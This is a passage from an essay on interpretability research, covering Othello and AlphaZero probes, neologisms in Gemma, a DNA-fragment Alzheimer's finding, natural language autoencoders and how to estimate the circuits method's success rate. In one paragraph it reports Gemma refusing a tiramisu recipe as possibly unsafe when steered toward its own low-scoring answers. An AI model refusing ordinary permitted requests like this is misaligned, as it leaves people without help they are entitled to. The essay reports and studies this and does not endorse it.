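But the circles did not explain the whole improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles from the trained model back into the original one, accuracy on the months rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most-changed directions instead recovered most of the gain. Training had evidently changed something else that mattered, which the description of the circles left out. This may be connected to Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama often adds correctly and then picks the wrong month, since more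 regular inputs would not necessarily correct that later step.

### The board that looked nonlinear

Researchers had trouble finding the feature in the Othello case because they had described it in the wrong terms. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it rated most likely were still legal 99.99% of the time.

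Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only use a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer of neurons were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

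Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, replacing black and white with "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
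| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

colour = owner × turn

A disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is must be black on black's turn and white on white's. If the model stores the owner and the turn separately, a linear probe can't recover the colour, because the colour is the product of the two and the probe can only compute a weighted sum. The probe can still recognize empty squares, about half the board on average, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about three-quarters of the time, which is how well the linear probes did.

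Representing the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the model needs to learn them only once.

Nanda and colleagues also used the new labels to change the model's board. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations, then compared the model's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. This was slightly better than Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which averaged 0.12 errors.

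The learned board does not explain everything the Othello model does. From about the middle of a game, the model often identified the legal moves before it had computed the full board, so it probably also uses shortcuts. Nikankin and colleagues cite research showing that it relies on many heuristics, as language models seem to do in arithmetic. The original model was also small and was trained only on Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support for a learned board in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

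"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary ideas, so the feature was always easy to describe. It was unexpected because people watching a board game usually think of the discs by colour. But it looked complicated for a while, as modular multiplication did until researchers used the right transform.

### Why known mathematics was enough

All these mechanisms use mathematics that people already knew. The circles are another case of Fourier analysis, which dates from the early nineteenth century. Goodfire acknowledges in its article that they probably seem like an "alien solution" for storing a number, then explains them in a paragraph. Explaining the comparison of lengths by rotation takes some geometry, and explaining the Othello board takes only a change of labels.

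This makes the worry about the circuits method less serious, because the method does not require mechanisms to be intuitive. Few people would think of storing 17 as positions on four circles, but anyone who knows about remainders can follow the idea and test it. Mathematics contains many structures that people can understand but would not guess in advance. If networks often use such structures, researchers can explain much more than the features they expected.

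The choice of tasks makes this conclusion less secure. Addition, dates, line lengths and Othello all have exact rules, so researchers could calculate what the model should track and look for it. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their geometric approach is straightforward for known quantities such as counts but difficult for concepts that are hard to quantify. Even for counting, they made little progress with probes at first because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent clearly. Attribution graphs then helped them find the right ones.

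Researchers also found some of this mathematics because they were looking for it. Goodfire says its team would not have discovered the addition mechanism without earlier work showing that language models store numbers on circles. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined their heuristics in terms that people can recognize. They couldn't clearly identify the patterns of the 9% of important neurons that matched none of these heuristics. Those neurons might follow a rule that nobody has thought of yet, a rule that is hard to put into words, or no simple rule.

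A better test of hard-to-describe features would use a task without a formula, such as judging whether a remark is sarcastic. Researchers could not calculate the right intermediate quantities beforehand and might have to study the model to find out which ones matter.

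## Whether people can learn a network's concepts

The mechanisms researchers have explained in language models all drew on ideas people already had. It is less clear whether people can learn a concept that nobody has yet. Those who expect networks to contain alien concepts think people sometimes can't, while optimists think people can learn nearly every concept that matters. Chess is a good place to test this, because programs play much better than people and a player who learns a new concept should find better moves.

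Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. The overlap may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. This shows only that familiar concepts are harder to detect in the deeper layers, though the paper describes it as a drift toward "alien representations". People might still be able to learn whatever those layers represent instead.

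### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then to teach them to grandmasters. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often motivates the preferred line, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a vector v such that

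v · (activations in the preferred line at step t) > v · (activations in a worse line at step t)

at every step. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. They also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

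To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, researchers used positions in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The method finds a direction in the network's activations but doesn't explain how the weights compute it, so it gives only part of a circuits explanation.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of these vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by whether another network, the student, could learn them. For each vector, they collected more positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line met the same condition, as examples of the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play but chose the same move as the later version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student on some of the examples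 and tested it on the rest.

For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on a concept did better both on new examples of it and on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught them something about good play in general as well.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

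novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried. This test measures whether an idea appears in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero represents them, not whether anyone has ever thought of it.

The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

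### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the human experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

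| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, which made up for the apparent waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

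The sample is very small, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If study had no effect and gains were as likely as losses, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation.

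The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They could have tested it by having other strong players study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same final test, a comparison they made only for the student networks.

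### What the filter does to the inference

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the experiment can show only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, not what share of them people can learn. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, the teachability filter is likely to remove many of them before any person tries to learn them.

The 97.6% of candidates that failed were not necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the failures to the requirement that the student agree with its teacher on fewer than 20% of the examples. Some candidates may have failed because earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned them, and others may not have been real concepts.

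The filter is also flawed because it tests teachability on an earlier version of AlphaZero instead of on people. That version has the same design as its teacher, so it may easily learn things that people can't. A person might also understand from one good explanation something that the network can't learn from a few examples. Giving grandmasters a random sample of the novel concepts, including ones the student network had failed to learn, would be more informative.

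### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples alone, without words for them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, because describing it in existing words will make it sound like something familiar.

Hewitt and colleagues argue more generally that existing vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI. They say new words work better than longer descriptions in existing words, because people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly and would have no easy way to form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also think that an unfamiliar name reminds researchers to check their own expectations. If a neuron roughly tracks the sentiment of a text and researchers call it a "sentiment neuron",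 they will tend to assume that it tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment.

They also doubt that a complete map of features and circuits would be enough. They argue that mapping every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has not given neuroscientists a meaningful understanding of it. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can read the exact value of every weight in an artificial network and rerun the network as often as they like.

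As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted only the numbers for each new word until prompts containing it produced the responses they wanted.

Two of the researchers' three demonstrations taught the model a human concept. One new word made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. When the researchers asked the unmodified model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. The new word for variety greatly increased the model's chances.

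Only the third demonstration used a new word to teach people about the model. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, the model wrote effusively. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe, saying it might be unsafe. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. People learned something about Gemma's preferences, but they could describe it in ordinary words, so the demonstration doesn't show that a new word can convey a concept people lack.

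### A synonym that only machines understand

In the follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to explain its new words. They had trained one word to produce single-sentence answers, and when they asked a newer version of Gemma for synonyms, its answers included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, without using the new word, and the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

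English speakers would not take "lack" to mean "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym. To check the model's explanations, they replaced the new word in a prompt with each one and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it caused. Across seven simple concepts, the new words themselves produced an average of 92% of the change. Longer explanations, which another model summarized from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the first synonym Gemma gave produced 25%.

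This test is useful for finding explanations that have no effect on the model. But "lack" does well on it, and nobody could work out the concept from that word. The test measures whether an explanation works on a language model, so a high score doesn't show that a person who reads the explanation will understand the concept.

### A signal in blood samples

In medicine, researchers studying a network learned something that may be new to science. The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them, known as methylation. A classifier built on top of Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in a person's blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how the classifier did this.

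The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all of them closely tracked DNA fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire nobody had studied them systematically in Alzheimer's.

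To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 genome regions. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were most consistently informative and used them in a simple statistical classifier. They developed the classifier with data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random patient above a random person without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

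| Measurements used | Result on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The finding therefore has some support from independent data, but not much. With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the advantage of fragment length over methylation may be partly luck. Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how clinics collected the samples instead of the disease, and says that tests on larger groups are under way. Its *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind, but it seems premature to call the finding major until the larger tests are complete.

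As evidence about learning a network's concepts, the case resembles the high-low frequency detectors, because fragment length was unexpected but easy to understand.

### Translating activations into sentences

Other researchers have trained language models to describe a network's activations in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues, for example, train a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are known from the original text. This limits the training to things that people can already state and check, so it can't include examples of a concept that nobody understands.

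Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector h into a text, and the second tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

|h − reconstruction of h from the text|²

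so the first copy learns to write texts that help the second. In the finished systems, the reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The texts can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and made matching changes throughout. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

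The formula does not require the texts to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalizing large departures from that style. They acknowledge that the texts contain false claims, although the general theme is usually right.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the truth of the texts matters. The researchers trained two such systems on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting one from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first system's reconstructions captured 70% of the variation and the second's captured 68%. Yet another model, which checked the claims in the second system's texts against the original passages, rated 99.3% of them implausible. The first system did only somewhat better, and the share of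 its claims rated plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

This is likely because both systems usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word alone provides much of the information needed for the reconstruction. The false claims may also act as a kind of code that the second copy has learned to read. These results come from one small model and little training data. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, though only 24% of its claims about details were plausible, compared with 64% of its claims about themes.

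A fluent translation is weak evidence that the reader has understood the concept. The training rewards a text for what it conveys to another network, and that network may get the information from parts that mean nothing to a person. The system also has to write in existing words. If none fit a concept, it would probably describe the nearest familiar one, and the sentence would read just as smoothly.

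### Predicting, using and explaining

Whether any of these methods has taught people a concept depends on what counts as learning one. It could mean being able to predict what the network will do in a new case, to use the concept for one's own purposes, or to explain it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, native English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", and would notice the wrong order, but few could state the rule.

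The grandmasters' test measured prediction and use together. A player might have found AlphaZero's move by understanding the plan, or by guessing what sort of move a machine would play. To tell which, researchers could ask the players to continue the game against a strong opponent, because someone who had only guessed the first move would soon make mistakes. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar, letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Their experiment didn't test whether players could explain the moves, although one grandmaster described in detail why a particular move was useful.

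People can type the machine-only synonym "lack" to get shorter answers without knowing why it works. They can say what the Alzheimer's classifier measures and make predictions with it, but they don't know why the disease would change the length of DNA fragments, if it does.

The circuits method aims at explanation, and a grandmaster's skill in applying a network's concept would not be enough to explain it. That skill would still be evidence that the concept isn't alien, because people seldom learn to apply something completely beyond them. For someone checking whether a system is safe, accurate prediction may matter more than either explanation or skill, especially when the network's concept and the nearest human one give different answers.

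Researchers could test whether people can learn a network's concept by teaching one group a feature through many examples and giving another group only the best short label in existing words. Both groups would then predict how strongly the feature responds to new inputs for which the label gives the wrong answer. If the first group did much better, its members would have learned something that the label leaves out. If they did no better after long practice with several teaching methods, that would be some evidence that the concept is alien.

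## What explained cases imply about the unexplained ones

Researchers have explained a fair number of unexpected features and mechanisms, from high-low frequency detectors to the way a language model counts characters along a curve. These successes don't establish that researchers will be able to explain most of the others, because a list that leaves out the failures can't show how often the circuits method succeeds.

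### What a single success can show

One properly explained unexpected feature refutes the claim that the circuits method can't explain any. It doesn't show whether the method can explain most such features or only a few, because a method that can explain only a few will still sometimes succeed.

An invented example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose people would have expected 700 of a network's 1,000 features, and the method explains 90% of those but only 10% of the other 300.

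| | Expected | Unexpected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Unexplained | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| All features | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The method explains 66% of the features, including 30 unexpected ones. If researchers published one of those 30 explanations a month, they would have enough for two and a half years. Readers might well conclude that the method works well on unexpected features, although it fails on nine out of ten of them.

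Knowing that a method has succeeded at least once hardly helps to tell whether it is good or poor. With 300 unexpected features to try, a method that explains 90% of them and one that explains 10% are both practically certain to succeed at least once. Even at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, if the cases are independent. The number of successes would be more informative, but only alongside the number of attempts.

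Schubert and colleagues claim no more than these limits allow. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their existence proofs are "undoubtedly a biased sample" because their tools are limited.

### Why the success rate is hard to estimate

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate case. InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in one layer, but they all draw on the same two components through rotated copies of one pattern of weights. If the explanation is right for one detector, it is almost certainly right for the others, and if it is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for all. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases. For n cases whose outcomes have a correlation of r with one another,

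effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifteen unrelated neurons, with r = 0, count as fifteen cases. With r = 0.9, fifteen detectors count as about 1.1.

Olah sees such families as a reason for hope, because people can understand a huge number of features if the features share a structure, as database entries do. But families also make the success rate depend on what is counted. Suppose the method has explained 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, and those 60 form four families of fifteen. The success rate by neuron is 60%. Researchers may be unable to group the other 40 neurons until they understand them. If each of the 40 is a separate case, the method has explained 4 of 44 cases, or 9%. If they form four more families, it has explained 4 of 8, or 50%.

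The next difficulty is that published cases are not a random sample, since researchers tend to study, explain and publish the easier ones. With a random sample, they would draw features by lot, try to explain every one and report every result. If a share p of all features defeats the method, the chance of drawing n features without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n random draws falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. A researcher who explained 30 randomly drawn features without a failure could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 10%. After 300 draws without a failure, the limit would be about 1%. We can't infer such a limit from 30 published successes, because nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

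By the same rule, a sample can easily miss rare failures. If one feature in a hundred can't be explained, a researcher needs to sample about 300 features to have a 95% chance of finding one that can't.

A random sample of 100 features from the invented network would typically contain 66 successes, which would put the overall success rate between about 56 and 75%. But only about 30 of those features would be unexpected, and with three successes among them, the success rate on unexpected features could be anywhere from 2 to 27%.

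Even that calculation assumes that researchers can tell which features are unexpected, but they can't tell whether anyone predicted a feature until they know what it is. This is the hardest of the difficulties to overcome. In the invented network, researchers could sort the 660 explained features into 630 expected and 30 unexpected ones, but they couldn't sort the other 340. The method would have explained every unexpected feature if those 340 were all expected, but only 30 out of 370, or 8%, if they were all unexpected. The results fit any success rate on unexpected features from 8% to 100%, and examining more features in the same way would not narrow the range.

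Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model and found three features that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers then noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. When they decoded the strings that activated the feature, they found ordinary readable text.

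Bricken and colleagues compare this discovery to the high-low frequency detectors because nobody would have thought to look for it. If they had stopped a day earlier, the third feature would have been recorded as a failure, and nobody would have known whether it was expected or unexpected.

Asking people for written predictions before a survey would make it easier to classify the explained cases as expected or unexpected, but would do little to help classify the unexplained ones. Researchers have seldom collected such predictions. Lindsey and colleagues believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgment because they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison.

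### Early measurements

Several groups have measured how often they can explain parts of a network that they did not pick for being easy. For the reason just given, none has measured the success rate on unexpected features, but their results give some reason to be less optimistic.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and each explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a little over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly.

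Many of these failures probably had ordinary causes. Single neurons in language models are often polysemantic, so a short description may not fit them, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. But the researchers also found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, while GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly. This is roughly what we would expect if the circuits method could explain only intuitive features, although interesting neurons aren't necessarily unexpected.

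Even the 0.3% figure may be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired for all the texts that matched their explanations and for no others, and whether changing a neuron affected how the model used the concept in the explanation. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Bricken and colleagues obtained much better results for autoencoder features. They divided each feature's range of activation into eleven equal intervals and sampled examples from every interval, not only the strongest. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. A high rating required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the effect on the model's output.

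The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval from a feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. By this measure, people could understand the typical feature, not only the ones the researchers chose to write about.

The result has limits, though. Jermyn was the only rater, and the model had just 512 neurons. The researchers also excluded 460 of the autoencoder's 4,096 features because they either never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly. The explanations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. The median of 12 also doesn't measure how badly the lower half did.

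### More recent rates

In the best-known result for a commercial language model, Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a share of prompts, not features, and the researchers judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying. They add that even their successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

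A failure to find features in this kind of study is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems that the model wrote and found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of them. In the other poems, the method may have failed by missing the features the model used to plan, or the model may not have planned ahead.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

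Gao and colleagues worked out by hand how three of these circuits functioned, spending about a day on each. In one, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

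A prediction like that is good evidence for the explanation, but three out of 20 can't be read as a success rate, because the researchers chose those circuits for looking simple and do not report trying and failing to interpret the other 17. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

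Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closer to a proper sampling experiment in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They drew nonzero weights at random from the neuron layers of four models, including one of the sparse models from Gao and colleagues. After setting a weight to zero, they recorded where the model's predictions changed most and had another language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places.

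To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid, which they call recovery. They then restored it only where the rule did *not* apply, and call the share of damage undone there the inverse:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

One weight in the Python model, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring it at those words undid all of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid none, so this rule scored 1. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

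The table gives the share of weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on new text, and under a stricter test that required a reliably high average over ten more samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
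| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seemed to have a meaning at first, but almost none of those meanings passed the strict test. Researchers who checked their rules only against the original text would have overestimated their success thirtyfold.

The rates for the sparse models are probably too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and symbols. A weight that matters when a phrase refers to a person would count as a failure, even though its role is easy to state. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. And a rule describes only when a weight matters, whereas the circuits method also aims to explain what the weight contributes.

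Outside language, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. In each trial, a judge had to pick which of five excerpts did not belong to the feature. The judge did better than chance on 61 of the 141 sampled features (43%).

That is a low bar. A feature typically had 42 trials and needed 14 correct answers, or a third, to pass, while guessing would give about eight. If none of the features had meant anything, about seven of the 141 would still have passed by luck. The paper relies on a stricter standard of at least half the answers correct. It also sampled only features that fire moderately often, after finding that almost none of the most frequently active features had a clear meaning. So the rate for one autoencoder can depend heavily on which of its features researchers sample.

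The figures from these studies range from 0.3% to 43%, but they don't form a trend, because the studies counted different things (neurons, prompts, weights and features) and defined success differently. Still, random samples gave much worse results than published case studies.

### Activity that belongs to no known feature

All rates for autoencoder features leave out part of the model's activations, because an autoencoder reproduces them only approximately. The missing part belongs to none of the features, so nobody tries to explain it and it never counts as a failure.

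Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this unexplained part in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For an activation vector x, the error is

error = x − (the autoencoder's reconstruction of x)

If autoencoders merely missed a lot of ordinary features, a linear formula should predict much of their error, because each missing feature would be a direction in x. In such a formula, each number in the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. When tested, the formula predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72% depending on the autoencoder.

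The other half of the error, the unpredictable part, is more worrying because in the middle layers it stayed about the same size as autoencoders grew, provided that the number of features active at a time did not change. The predictable part shrank, presumably because the larger dictionaries included more of the missing features. If this continues, researchers will never remove the unpredictable part by building larger dictionaries of the same kind.

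Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well than the other did, and its features were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable part also worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The remainder that autoencoders leave unexplained may consist of something other than features along single directions, or it may partly result from a flaw in the autoencoders. Choosing the active features more carefully for each input reduced the remainder only slightly, but using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. So at least some of it has structure that a better tool can find. The remainder is a reason to doubt that a list of features will ever be complete, but it is weak evidence that the unexplained part is beyond human understanding.

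The size of the error is also a poor measure of how many features are missing. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In an easier version of the test, where every feature was equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9% of the features, while another reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three features.

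Nobody knows how many features real models have. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah made a rough estimate from an autoencoder with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model, Claude, also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found. On that estimate, explaining all 13 million would cover at most about 1% of the total.

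Olah suggested that these rare features could be the vast majority and that the rarest may be practically impossible to find. The success rate over all features would then be very low, but most of the missing features might be as unremarkable as one for a particular café.

### Weighting features by their effect

Counting every feature equally is therefore a questionable way to measure understanding. An alternative is to weight each feature by how much it affects the network's behaviour:

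weighted rate = (total effect of the explained features) / (total effect of all features)

In the invented network, the method explained 66% of the features. If each unexpected feature has five times the effect of an expected one, the rate weighted by effect falls to 780 out of 2,200, or 35%. If it has a fifth of the effect, the weighted rate rises to 636 out of 760, or 84%. So whether the method explains most of the network's behaviour depends on how much effect unexpected features have compared with expected ones.

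There is some evidence that the explained parts tend to be important. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that about a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed their strict test, compared with 15% and 9.6% of all nonzero weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values, and checked which features were stable, meaning that they kept reappearing. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features fire less often. The stable features were also easier to interpret, and 4.5 times as many of them received a perfect score. Explanations of unstable features more often mentioned fragments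 of words, capital letters or punctuation.

These results support the optimists, since they suggest that the features that matter most are the easiest to explain. Bricken and colleagues' figures also support them. When they replaced the activations of their small model's neurons with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the layer kept 79% of its benefit to the model's predictions. An autoencoder with 131,072 features, which also allowed more to be active at once, preserved 94.5%. But the researchers warn against taking such percentages at face value, because each further gain may require many more features. The percentages also measure how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations, not how many of its features people understand.

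All these measures also average over ordinary text, so they can hide a rare but important effect. Suppose a weight affects only one token in 100,000, but divides the probability of the right answer there by about 150. That adds 5 to the loss at that token but only 0.00005 to the average loss, which is half the threshold for counting a weight as influential in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study. That token could be the one that matters to someone who wants to know whether a model behaves dangerously in unusual situations.

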